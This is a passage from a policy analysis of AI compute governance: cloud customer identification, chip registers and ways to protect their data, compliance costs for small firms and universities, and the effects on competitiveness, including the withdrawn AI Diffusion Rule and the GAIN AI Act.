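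The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, warned that identity documents could be stolen in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (IaaS is rented computing infrastructure). Few people have an electronic ID, it said, so cloud firms would collect scans of paper documents, which hackers could steal and reuse. ITIF also said that the people the government most wants to find would lie, use stolen identities or hide behind shell companies, in which case most of the records would describe honest customers.

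ITIF objected that reports on AI training would weaken foreign customers' trust in American cloud firms. These customers don't want the American government to know how and why they use cloud services, and that information may include trade secrets. ITIF feared that the reports would become "the CLOUD Act of AI reporting". The CLOUD Act, passed in 2018, lets American authorities demand data from American providers even when it is stored abroad. France and other European governments already cite that law as a reason to distrust American cloud firms.

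A high threshold would answer most of the complaints about personal data, because a register limited to customers above it would add few personal records to those cloud firms already hold. Renting 760 H100s, roughly the 12 million TPP threshold, costs about $16.6 million a year at $2.50 per chip-hour. Few bloggers or dissidents spend that much, and a cloud firm already knows a good deal about anyone who does. The November 2026 BIS rule also gives data centers a reason to find out where their largest customers are headquartered.

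The threshold doesn't address ITIF's concern about trade secrets, because the customers above it are the ones with secrets about AI development. Cloud firms could reduce the risk by keeping the identity records themselves and reporting only that a covered customer exists. To reassure foreign customers, a government would also have to limit its own access to the records by law.

The i2Coalition also cited a presidential advisory committee's 2023 finding that identity checks were unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American computing services. That finding is about cyberattacks, and a hacker might need only one cheap server and a stolen credit card to carry one out. Renting hundreds of AI chips for months under a false name is harder, although a well-funded shell company could still do it.

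### Monitoring built into the chip

Ball's strongest objection is to chips that would examine their own computations for signs of misuse. He says such checks would amount to "a government-mandated security vulnerability in all frontier AI computing hardware" and could let the government watch everything people do on those chips. He also expects them to drive some users to an underground market.

Ball's precedent is the American telephone network. A federal law requires phone companies to build in access for police wiretaps, and Chinese hackers got into the companies' systems at least partly through that access. Ball grants that monitoring on the chip would have one advantage, because it could track how people use models with published weights, which the developers can't do.

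The comparison with wiretaps fits a feature that reads computations better than one that only reports a chip's location. Scher and Thiergart note that a location test can be designed to reveal only a chip's general area. A thief who extracted the chip's secret key could fake that location but couldn't read the owner's model with the key alone. Ball's argument still applies in part to location tests, because any software that answers outside messages gives attackers one more thing to probe. It doesn't apply to a register of serial numbers, which requires no change to the chip.

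### Records that reveal less

The simplest protection is to collect less data. A register meant only to support a halt could leave out training plans and planned purchases, and delete old chip counts once inspectors no longer need them. Section 705 already limits collection somewhat, because before using it officials have to define the purpose of an inquiry and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. But with a smaller register, officials would have to request any missing facts after the halt began. Questioning 25 companies might take days, and questioning 1,000 could take weeks.

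Companies could also report ranges, such as 10,000 to 30,000 chips in a named metropolitan area. A thief would learn less about the company's capacity, but so would officials. A company that bought 25,000 chips and secretly resold 14,000 would still have 11,000, so its report would still be accurate. During a halt, inspectors wouldn't know that any chips were missing until they counted them.

Another option is to leave the full record with the company until a legal trigger, such as a formal declaration of a halt:

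1. The law sets the fields and the format.
2. The company keeps the record up to date and gives the government only its name and a contact who is always on call.
3. When the trigger occurs, the company has 24 hours to hand over the record.

Section 705 offers a modest precedent for leaving records with companies. A company can keep its original documents on its premises if it provides a certified copy or agrees with the government on what the documents contain. If the government has no central file, thieves can't steal the records from it and the public can't request them. But the government would lose at least a day getting the records, and a company that wanted to keep training could use that time to alter them or go to court.

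Splitting the record makes theft harder without leaving everything to the company. One body could hold chip counts and sites under code numbers, and another could hold the list that matches codes to companies. If each had an independent 3 percent chance of a break-in each year, the chance of losing both halves in the same year would be 0.09 percent. In practice the risk would be higher, because the two bodies might use the same software or hire the same contractor. A thief might also recognize a famous site without the code list. During a halt, either body could delay enforcement by refusing to cooperate or by losing its network connection. Giving one half to an industry group, in the spirit of Ball's proposal, might reassure companies, but officials would then depend on that group in an emergency.

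A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, lets the government check a record later without holding it now. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing even one digit in the file produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string.

1. The company lists its chips and sites in a file and adds a long random number.
2. It computes the hash, which is 64 characters long under the common SHA-256 standard, and sends only the hash to the government.
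3. The government stores the hash with the date.
4. During an inspection or a halt, the company hands over the file and the random number.
5. The inspector computes the hash again. If it matches, the company hasn't changed the file since that date.

The random number prevents a thief from guessing the chip count. If a company hashed only the count, a thief could hash every number up to a million in about a second and see which one matched.

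A company can also prove one entry without revealing the others. It hashes each line together with a random number unique to that line, combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left, and files that final hash. To prove one line out of a million, it needs to show only about 20 other hashes, because 2^20 is roughly a million. An inspector visiting one data center could check that site's chips without seeing the rest of the company's list.

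A hash proves that a record hasn't changed, but not that it was accurate in the first place. Officials also can't add up hashes to find missing chips. If a company refuses to hand over its file, or claims to have lost it, the government has only a 64-character string that reveals nothing about the company's chips. A sales register would partly solve this. If Nvidia reported selling a company 40,000 chips, officials would know whom to ask, and the hash would expose any changes the company made to its record after the halt began. A sealed backup with a third party would help if the company lost its copy, although the backup could also be stolen.

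Scher and Thiergart describe a related way to check how companies have used their chips. Data centers would keep records of what the chips did, and inspectors would later rerun some of the work to see whether the results matched. The reruns would have to happen in a data center that both sides trusted not to leak the company's code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The method would also be too slow for the first days of a halt.

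### Estimating the expected loss

A rough estimate of the loss from theft needs three numbers:

expected loss per year = chance of a theft that year × number of companies in the record × extra damage per company

"Extra" means damage beyond what rivals could do with public information. The chance of theft is hard to estimate because there are so few cases. If the 2016 break-in was the only theft of unpublished filings in the 30 years since the SEC made electronic filing mandatory, the rate is about 3 percent a year, but a single event is consistent with a true rate from about 0.1 to 19 percent a year.

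The damage figures below are guesses for the 25 companies assumed to exceed the 10^20 threshold. The lowest is $2 million per company for extra security and legal work. The middle one assumes that leaked purchase plans raise the price of a $4 billion chip order by half a percent, or $20 million. The highest adds $30 million for leaked training plans that help a rival catch up by two weeks, at the $2.2 million a day that the example cluster loses in value.

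| What the record holds | Damage per company | Expected loss at 3 percent | Range from 0.1 to 19 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count, site and owner | $2 million | $1.5 million a year | $0.05 million to $9.5 million |
| Also customers and planned purchases | $20 million | $15 million a year | $0.5 million to $95 million |
| Also training plans | $50 million | $38 million a year | $1.3 million to $238 million |

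The paperwork for a report on clusters alone would cost these 25 companies about $120,000 to $160,000 a year. If the chance of theft is 3 percent, the expected loss for even the least sensitive record is about ten times that amount, though at 0.1 percent it would be less than the paperwork cost.

Storing 25 companies' records together makes the worst year much worse, though it doesn't by itself raise the average loss. If the records include training plans, one theft would cost $1.25 billion. A combined store is also a more tempting target, and foreign intelligence services are more capable than the people who hacked EDGAR, so the estimated 3 percent chance of theft may be too low.

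The loss to the public could be smaller than the losses in the table. If an American supplier uses a leak to charge an American buyer $20 million more, the supplier gains what the buyer loses. The country gets no offsetting gain if a foreign government steals the plans.

The same multiplication works for lawful disclosure and for use by other agencies, but there is even less evidence about how often either would happen. The damage figures would be easier to improve, because an agency could ask companies to rank the fields by sensitivity instead of putting a price on each. Companies have an incentive to exaggerate a price, but they would gain little from ranking a street address as more sensitive than a training plan.

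## Effects on smaller developers, cloud firms and universities

Fixed compliance costs burden small firms most. A lawyer takes as long to read a rule for a company with 300 chips as for one with 100,000, but the smaller company has far fewer chips to spread the cost over.

### The same program at three sizes

The table shows the same compliance program, costing $200,000 a year, at three organizations. Computing spend includes only the chips' yearly loss in value, which is $8,000 for a $40,000 chip that lasts five years.

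| Organization | Chips | Computing spend per year | Program's share of spend | Program's cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | 100,000 | $800 million | 0.025% | $2 |
| Mid-sized cloud firm | 5,000 | $40 million | 0.5% | $40 |
| University cluster | 300 | $2.4 million | 8.3% | $667 |

The program costs as much as owning 25 chips, which is a twelfth of the university's cluster but a negligible share of the lab's.

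Whether $200,000 is realistic depends on the requirement's design. A member of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition) estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a customer identification program. Spread over ten years at 7 percent, that comes to about $133,000 a year before running costs. The coalition opposed the rule, but the figure is of the same order of magnitude as BIS's high estimate of $93,500 per firm. For a report that covers only clusters, $200,000 is far too high. If the report took 40 hours a year, the university would spend about $5,000 to $6,000, or roughly 0.2 percent of its computing spend.

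Some costs grow with the firm, which narrows the gap between small and large firms. American banks, for example, have to verify their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. GAO studied 11 banks and found that in 2018 this work cost about 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1 percent at each of the three largest. Across all 11, the share ranged from 0.4 to 2.4 percent, according to Banking Exchange's *The Cost of AML Compliance for US Banks*. That sixfold difference is much smaller than the 333-fold difference in the table, presumably because a bank with more customers has more customers to check. Customer identification costs for cloud firms would probably follow the banks' pattern, while the cost of a license application would be closer to the pattern in the table.

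GAO's bank figures suggest that the cloud proposal would cost less than one industry estimate. SIIA (2024), a software trade association, said the proposal could cost $2.5 billion a year and called the burden "particularly acute" for small and medium-sized companies. It multiplied $48.6 billion of American cloud infrastructure revenue by 5.2 percent, the share of revenue that it says banks spent on customer checks in 2019. In GAO's sample, verifying identities made up about 29 percent of the banks' compliance costs. If the cloud industry spent as large a share of its revenue on verifying identities as those banks spent of their expenses, it would spend roughly $56 million to $338 million, a range that includes BIS's high estimate of $172 million. The comparison is rough because GAO measured shares of expenses, not revenue, and looked at only 11 banks.

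### Where a high threshold works

Regulators usually protect small firms by setting the threshold so high that they never reach it, and this works for cluster reporting. The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires a US agency to analyze how a proposed rule would affect small organizations, unless the agency certifies that the rule won't have a significant impact on a substantial number of them. BIS certified this for its 2024 reporting proposal, according to the Federal Register notice. It defined a small business as one with at most $47 million in annual revenue and 1,500 employees. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at $25,000 each would cost $2.5 billion, or about 53 years of revenue for a firm at that revenue limit.

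A startup with billions of dollars from investors, 80 employees and no sales could meet that definition and still own a reportable cluster, though it could also afford the paperwork. Universities get no exemption, but their clusters are too small to be reportable.

A fixed threshold loses this advantage as chips improve, and Ball makes the same objection to thresholds for AI models. The 200 GB300s that reach 12 million TPP cost about $8 million, an amount a university or a young company can raise.

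Low thresholds also discourage universities from pooling chips, which they do because few can afford a large cluster alone. Ten universities with 150 GB300s each would all be below 12 million TPP, but a shared cluster of 1,500 would be well above it. Splitting a $200,000 program ten ways would cost each university $20,000 a year, or 1.7 percent of its computing spend. That cost is bearable, but they would avoid it by keeping their chips separate.

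### Where it fails

The cloud customer-identification proposal has no computing threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that four large providers dominate the market and that it couldn't tell how many small ones there are. About 99 percent of the telecommunications resellers in its high-end cost estimate have fewer than 500 employees. The bureau considered excluding small firms but decided against it, because attackers could use an unregulated provider to reach the wider network.

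That reasoning is sound for cyberattacks but weaker for AI training. A host with 50 chips can't support a frontier training run, so exempting it would add little risk unless a customer rented from dozens of exempt hosts at once and managed to train across them.

BIS offered providers an exemption from customer identification if they applied and showed that they followed security best practices, including a program to deter abuse of their services. Exempt providers would then have to notify BIS every year that they still did so. The exemption could be worthwhile for a large provider with a security team, but a small one would have to write an abuse-deterrence program to avoid writing a customer identification program.

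Universities might have to comply too. The proposal's definition of a cloud service includes free ones, so a university that gives researchers abroad accounts on its cluster could count as a provider. But the proposal defines an account as a "formal business relationship", which may not describe an academic collaboration. The university would need a lawyer to decide whether it has to comply, and the legal fee would be the same for a cluster of any size.

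An ownership register affects small firms through resale. Suppose a cloud company retires 1,000 H100s and a dealer sells them in 125 servers of eight chips each. If each transfer takes the seller and the buyer one hour each, at $118 an hour, the 125 sales cost $29,500 in staff time, or about $30 per chip. Selling all 1,000 chips to another cloud company would take one filing and cost about 24 cents per chip.

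Buyers would then have duties of their own. A laboratory that bought one used server for an assumed $80,000 might spend ten hours a year keeping up with the rules and confirming that it still had the chips. This would cost $1,180 a year, or 1.5 percent of the purchase price. Dealers would probably have to lower their prices to compensate, and the original owners would get less for their old chips.

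Exempting anyone with fewer than 100 chips would spare small buyers, but officials would lose track of all 1,000 chips, and a smuggler could buy them eight at a time. As a compromise, dealers could be required to report each sale while small buyers remain exempt. Officials would then know who bought each used server from the dealer, but not where it went next. A sales register would require no filings from small buyers because only chip makers file, though a startup that designs its own chips would also have to file.

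### What renters would pay

Most startups rent their chips, so they would have no duties under an ownership register or cluster reporting, but their cloud hosts could pass on the cost of complying. If the mid-sized cloud firm spread its $200,000 program evenly over 5,000 chips, it would add less than half a cent to an hourly price of $2.50. A startup that rented 500 chips all year would pay $20,000 more on a bill of about $11 million. If a host with 100,000 chips spread the same cost evenly, that startup would pay only $1,000 more.

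Competition would therefore limit how much of the program's cost the mid-sized host could pass on to customers. At full use, its chips would bring in about $110 million a year. At an assumed profit margin of 5 percent, absorbing the full cost would reduce its profit by nearly 4 percent. The startup would hardly see a difference, but over time it might have fewer hosts to choose from.

Hosts may also decide that some customers aren't worth checking. A customer who spends $20,000 a year brings in $2,000 of profit at a 10 percent margin. The i2Coalition cites a survey of global banks that put the cost of a single customer review at $500 to $4,500, and a host that spent $4,500 would lose money on that customer in the first year. But the banks in GAO's sample spent only $5 to $44 on ordinary checks for each new account, and $15 on average, so BIS's estimate of $39 looks reasonable for a simple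 customer. The higher figures are more plausible for a company with foreign owners in several countries.

Banks have dropped customers for this kind of reason. In a survey for GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019), 40 of 86 banks that served money transmitters, which send payments abroad for their customers, said they had closed at least one such account over money-laundering concerns between 2014 and 2016. GAO also estimated that 80 percent of banks near the southwestern border had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk, with a margin of error of 11 points. Neither number measures how many honest customers lost their accounts, since some of the accounts may have belonged to criminals. But the closures suggest that cloud renters with unusual ownership or customers abroad would have more to fear from being refused service than from higher prices. Requiring customer identification only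 above a computing threshold would protect the smallest of these renters.

SIIA also says that cloud firms would have to renegotiate existing contracts to get the information the proposal required about AI training, and that many foreign customers would be reluctant to give it. A large customer can bargain over what it discloses, but a startup renting computing power usually has to accept the host's standard terms.

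### The advantage of being approved

An operator with advance approval does not have to wait for each license. BIS already offers this approval to foreign data centers, and the AI Diffusion Rule would have offered it to large cloud firms. A competitor without it loses about $1,360 per chip if its chips sit idle during a license review of average length (62 days). That is 34 times the $40 per chip that a $200,000 program costs the mid-sized cloud firm.

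If getting approved cost a hypothetical $1 million in security work, audits and legal fees, a firm would break even after about 735 chips. A cloud company that planned to add 5,000 would save $5.8 million. A university that planned to add 300 would lose almost $600,000, so it would apply for individual licenses instead and try to file early. Approval therefore need not be limited to the very largest firms, as long as officials judge applicants on security rather than size or past volume.

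Approval can also favor firms by nationality. The November 2026 rule exempts some customers with American headquarters, and small American companies benefit from that exemption as much as large ones.

### Evidence from the EU's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began enforcing on May 25, 2018, limits how companies collect and use personal data. It applies to firms of all sizes, and fines can reach 4 percent of worldwide revenue. Economists have studied its effects on small technology firms in more detail than the effects of any chip rule.

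In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) tracked the outside vendors that websites use for advertising, hosting, audience measurement and similar services. They selected more than 27,000 sites from the top 2,000 in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. Throughout 2018, they repeatedly visited each site using software that made them appear to be in France and recorded which vendors' domains the browser contacted.

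One week after enforcement began, websites' ties to vendors had fallen by 15 percent. Three-quarters of that drop happened within two days of the deadline, which makes another cause unlikely. Websites were more likely to keep the top vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent, with Google and Facebook gaining the most share. The rise didn't depend on whether a site asked visitors for consent. Johnson and colleagues conclude that websites' choices drove it, and suggest that sites may prefer large vendors because those vendors offer better products or compliance.

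By the end of 2018, both overall measures had returned to their earlier levels, but advertising had not fully recovered. Its vendors had lost 24 percent of their ties in the first week and were still down 6 percent, while concentration had risen 25 percent and was still up 6 percent. Regulators had scrutinized advertising most closely, but they issued no fines in the industry until the end of 2020, so the rebound may reflect weak enforcement. Vendor use had also been growing for years, so it may have remained below the level it would have reached without the law. Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group to estimate that level.

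A second group of economists, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), compared the change in venture deals in the EU with the change in the United States to control for worldwide trends. Their paper, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, used data from January 2014 to April 2019. After the law took effect, EU ventures made 26.1 percent fewer deals a month relative to American ones, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS. The relative fall was 30.3 percent for ventures up to three years old and 34 percent for early-stage deals. The effects were larger in the first six months than in the next six.

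*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) extended the earlier data through 2019 and separated deals by the lead investor's location. Relative to deals in American ventures, deals in the EU led by American investors fell by about 21 percent. Those led by EU investors fell by 13 percent, but that result wasn't statistically significant. Americans also became more likely to join deals led by European investors, which offset part of the loss. Distance seems to have mattered because foreign investors find it harder to judge whether a young company complies with an unfamiliar law.

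These percentages are not forecasts for chip rules, because the GDPR is much broader. It restricts the use of data, which was many of these companies' main product, and it covers even a two-person startup if it handles Europeans' data. A sales register would cover only chip makers and impose no restrictions. Cluster reporting would add a few weeks of staff time a year at companies that own billions of dollars' worth of chips. Neither is likely to measurably reduce investment in startups.

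Customer identification and licensing have more in common with the GDPR. They too expose firms to penalties under standards that may be unclear at first, and give customers a reason to choose a supplier that looks safe. Investors would also find it harder to value a startup whose business plan depends on a license. The effect on cloud firms could be slower than the GDPR's effect on web vendors, because an AI developer may have a contract for several years, while a website can drop a vendor by deleting some code. It could also last longer, because a developer that has moved its data and software to a large host has little reason to move back.

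### Would licensing entrench the largest firms?

In *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), columnist Erick Erickson argues that companies that can't repeal a law take control of the people who enforce it. His example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new major long-distance airline (a "trunk carrier").

Ball explains that even without corruption, officials in a complex technical field can find it hard not to defer to the companies they regulate, because they know less than those companies do. But he doubts that technology companies would lead a push for rules that protect incumbents, because they have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. He worries more that lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies would use a central regulator to hold back AI products that compete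 with them. He proposes instead that several private bodies, overseen by the government, certify developers and compete with one another on cost and methods.

Other writers blame concentration on too little regulation. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026) that the government never properly regulated the markets AI depends on, such as cloud computing, search and app stores, which let a few companies dominate them. They want Congress to create a new expert agency. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a crash like those of the railroad era, unless regulators act first.

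The two sides are mostly discussing different kinds of rules. Ramzanali, Lenhart and Wheeler argue for rules that restrain dominant companies, which a cluster license wouldn't do by itself. They do show that an unregulated market isn't automatically open to newcomers. At the frontier, the $4 billion price of the example cluster keeps out far more firms than a $200,000 application would.

Erickson's example applies to licenses but not to registers, because nobody needs permission to appear in a register. How well it applies depends on what officials may consider. The airline board decided whether the public needed another carrier, so existing airlines could argue that it didn't. A law could require officials to judge cluster licenses only on security and safety, not on whether the market needs another AI developer. Large companies would still have more lawyers and more contact with officials.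 Mid-sized firms that can afford a few thousand chips but not a permanent office in Washington would be most at risk.

### Remedies

The table below shows how four remedies, and one combination, would affect the university with 300 chips. It splits the cost of the $200,000 program into three invented amounts: $80,000 for legal work and procedures, $70,000 for record-keeping software and $50,000 for a government fee.

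| Remedy | University's yearly cost | Share of computing spend | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | 8.3% | Heaviest burden on small owners |
| Exemption below 1,000 chips | $0 | 0% | Officials don't know the cluster exists |
| One host files for ten universities | $20,000 | 0.8% | The host holds all ten universities' records |
| Free government software | $130,000 | 5.4% | A flaw in it would affect every user |
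| Fee of $10 per chip | $153,000 | 6.4% | Legal and software costs remain |
| Free software and a fee of $10 per chip | $83,000 | 3.5% | Legal costs remain |

An exemption saves the most, but like the tiers in the March 2026 draft, it makes the duties jump at a threshold. An owner with 999 chips might stop growing or put additional chips in a separate company. Counting all chips under common control would keep owners from avoiding the duties by splitting their chips between companies. Increasing the duties gradually with the number of chips would reduce the incentive to stop growing. For example, owners of 1,000 chips could file a one-page notice and owners of 10,000 a full report.

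Shared filing suits firms that rent chips, because the host already knows how many chips each customer uses and where they are. But SIIA points out that cloud firms can normally see only the amount and type of computing power a customer uses, not how the customer trains its models. If a scheme required details about training, the startup would still have to provide them.

If the government spent $5 million a year on free software that 1,000 firms used, it would pay $5,000 per firm and save each firm $70,000. Large companies would probably keep their own systems, so the software should also accept files from those systems.

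Scaled fees help only if the scheme charges a large fee in the first place. At $10 per chip, the university would pay $3,000 and the owner of 100,000 chips would pay $1 million. The $1 million may be more than it costs officials to review the larger application, in which case the fee is partly a tax on size.

Legal work is the hardest part to reduce, and the i2Coalition says that small providers without the resources for it would operate under constant legal uncertainty. It asked for safe harbors, which are steps that protect a firm from penalties if it follows them. The government could publish a standard program that a small host could adopt unchanged. The coalition also wanted hosts to be allowed to rely on a customer's own certification about its AI models. A small host then wouldn't have to hire AI experts to inspect its customers' work, but officials would have to discover any false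 certifications themselves.

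## Effects on national competitiveness

Opponents who say a chip rule would hurt a country's competitiveness may mean that companies will build their clusters abroad, that foreign buyers will choose other suppliers, that developers at home will slow down, or that allies will resent oversight by a foreign government. A rule could cause one of these effects without the others, so each claim needs its own evidence.

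### Four separate claims

A company might build abroad to avoid a cluster license, because a long or unpredictable review can cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. A sales register gives it no reason to move, since the chip maker reports the sale wherever the chips go, and cluster reporting costs too little to affect the decision. Researchers could test whether licensing drives companies abroad by comparing clusters just above the license threshold with those just below it. If companies moved only the larger clusters abroad after the rule took effect, the license would be the likely cause. The announcement of a foreign data center is weak evidence on its own, because large cloud companies build in many countries anyway.

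Export licenses, location tests, customer identification, or an ownership register that follows chips across borders could drive foreign buyers to other suppliers. The best evidence of this would be deliveries of non-American chips to buyers who could have had American ones. How much a lost buyer costs depends on supply. If Nvidia has more orders than chips, it sells to the next customer and loses almost nothing that year. It loses sales later if the buyer rewrites its software for another company's chips and never returns.

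Domestic developers would slow down mainly if a license or its conditions kept chips idle. Comparing the number of days between installing chips and using them, before and after the rule, would measure this delay. A few hundred hours of paperwork won't slow a company with thousands of employees unless it falls on the few engineers who run its largest training jobs. A developer that slows down falls behind its foreign rivals only if they don't slow down too.

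Allies have reason to object to any design that reaches across their borders, such as a register of chips their companies own or an audit on their territory, but little reason to object when the United States collects reports on American clusters. An official protest is weak evidence of harm, because a government gives up nothing by protesting. The evidence would be stronger if a government refused to admit inspectors, barred its companies from sending data to Washington, or paid for chips of its own.

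### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have required

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is the best-known case in which opponents made several of these claims at once. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that it wanted to spread advanced AI among trusted users while keeping it from hostile ones. The rule required a license to export advanced chips anywhere, with some exceptions.

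Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy almost freely. China and other arms-embargoed countries remained shut out. Buyers everywhere else could use the small-order exception, apply for a license under a national limit, or become approved operators. The rule's text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), sets the limits in total processing performance (TPP). The chip counts below are rounded.

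| Limit | TPP | H100s | GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 450 |
| One country's licensed chips, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 13,200 |
| The same, if its government gave security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 26,300 |

Meta's Prometheus site alone had about 15 times the computing power of the 50,000 H100s that an ordinary country could license over three years. The limits were the same for every country. *The Parting Blow*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that India would have had the same limit as the Solomon Islands and predicts "a compliance nightmare for everyone, including BIS".

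Approved operators had far higher limits. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), a company approved for one country could have bought the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips through 2027. A company from an allied country could apply for worldwide approval, but then had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and the 18 allies, and less than 7 percent in any other single country. If it owned the equivalent of a million H100s, it could have put 250,000 outside those countries, spread over at least four others.

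The rule also contained parts of two registers. For small orders, the exporter had to send BIS a signed statement from the buyer within 30 days of shipping. It also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, which is less than one rack of GB300s. Together these notices would have worked much like a sales register. Under a 2024 requirement, approved data centers already had to send BIS a twice-yearly inventory of the chips they had received (Export Compliance Daily, 2024), which is close to an ownership register.

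The paperwork for small orders would have been cheap. If a buyer and an exporter together spent five hours (an invented figure) on each year's statement and notices, their time would have cost $590 at the $118 hourly rate BIS used in its cloud proposal. The buyer could have bought up to $18 million worth of GB300s that year, at $40,000 each.

Worldwide approval would have required more planning. BIS was to decide on a complete application within 30 days where possible, but the operator then had to notify BIS of each new data center 180 days before the first chips arrived. Most companies know where they will build that far ahead, but a company that wanted to fill a spare hall on short notice would have lost up to six months.

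### Objections and withdrawal

Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, said on the day BIS released the rule that it would restrict technology already found in ordinary gaming computers and weaken America's position without making the country safer. In April, the Semiconductor Industry Association said the controls were so complicated and far-reaching that they would harm the industry's long-term competitiveness, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Morrison Foerster reports that European Union officials feared losing access to chips they needed. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the 18 favored allies. A European cloud company could have bought chips freely for a site in Germany but would have faced a national limit in Poland.

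Most of these objections concern limits on who could buy chips, so they don't apply to a register, which sets no such limits. The industry association's complaint about complexity does apply, because a register with many exceptions and unclear definitions would also raise legal costs.

On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. But the same day, BIS warned companies that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could violate American export controls and lead to fines or prison, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* adds that new guidance documents required exporters to check more carefully where their technology would end up.

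The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. In September 2025, BIS put a replacement on its agenda, a framework for sharing AI technology with "trusted U.S. partners" (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls*, 2025). BIS formally removed most of the old rule on November 19, 2026, in the same document that introduced its controls on remote access. Michael Gayed, who writes an investment newsletter, lists the deleted parts in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), including the small-order exception, the country limits and the framework for approving data center operators. If the approval framework is gone, foreign data centers can no longer use it to avoid applying for each shipment.

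BIS kept some of the rule, including an exception for chip manufacturing and worldwide controls on chips that foreign plants make with American technology, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). BIS therefore still has a legal basis for tracking these chips abroad, which an ownership register covering foreign owners would need.

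### What an unenforced rule can teach

BIS never applied the AI Diffusion Rule's country limits, so the rule provides no direct evidence that companies would have moved clusters or that buyers would have changed suppliers. Gayed writes that the rule drove allied governments to negotiate with non-American suppliers. But negotiating doesn't mean they would have switched, since a buyer may talk to Huawei only to get better terms from Nvidia.

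The withdrawal also does not prove that the objections were right. The Biden administration issued the rule in its last week in office, and the next administration opposed much of its predecessor's AI policy. Industry and allied governments did protest before the decision, but nobody can tell whether the rule would have survived without their protests. The new administration also drafted a worldwide license, in March 2026, and withdrew it within days of the first press reports. These two failed attempts are a reason to expect strong resistance to any worldwide license.

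Researchers could still estimate how much trade the unenforced rule would have restricted. By the end of 2027, they could count the AI chips that each country outside the favored group has installed since 2025 and compare each country's total with the limit of 50,000 H100s. The limits would have affected few buyers if only five countries are above it, but would have blocked a large amount of trade if 40 are. The estimate would be imperfect because some buyers may have rushed to order before May 2025 and others may have delayed.

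A short-lived rule can also hurt companies. A company that spent $200,000 preparing for the May 15 deadline lost nearly all of that money when the rule was withdrawn two days before. Companies then had to guess which older policies still applied, because the rule had also written some of BIS's earlier guidance into law. They can't be sure how long the present controls will last either. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), from Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, describes American policy as divided between bargaining with China and strictly enforcing the controls, and considers a middle path more likely than either.

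### The GAIN AI Act and the right to buy first

A second dispute about competitiveness is over who gets chips first. The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025. Before each sale, companies seeking licenses to sell advanced chips to China and about two dozen other countries of concern would have had to give public notice and offer the chips to American buyers. They would also have had to certify that they had no backlog of American orders and could not reasonably foresee the sale causing one in the next 12 months.

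Supporters of the GAIN AI Act said it would ensure that American customers "aren't forced to wait in line behind China's tech giants". They also argued for "prioritizing domestic orders" to protect American market interests. Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, quotes both remarks in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* and takes the second as an admission that the act was protectionist. A supporter could answer that, in a race over AI, ensuring American developers have more chips than their Chinese competitors is itself a security goal.

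Howell mainly objects that the act would solve a problem that didn't exist. Nvidia said it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July 2025 that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years. Howell also expected license paperwork to slow deliveries and lost foreign revenue to leave chip makers with less to spend on research.

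Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argues that a buyer who knows an American company can take over its deal at the last minute will offer less. The public notices would also reveal the deal to competing suppliers. The discount depends on how often Americans would use their right. Suppose, with invented figures, that a Chinese company spends $2 million preparing to buy $100 million worth of chips, and there is a 20 percent chance that an American buyer takes them. The company can expect to waste $400,000 and might lower its offer by that much, or 0.4 percent.

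The argument about prices therefore conflicts somewhat with the argument that chips were plentiful. If American buyers could get all the chips they wanted, they would rarely take over a Chinese order, and the discount would be small. The notices and certifications would still cost money. Brookings points out that the definition of "backlog" depended on what counted as a standard delivery time, so officials could second-guess an honest forecast after demand changed.

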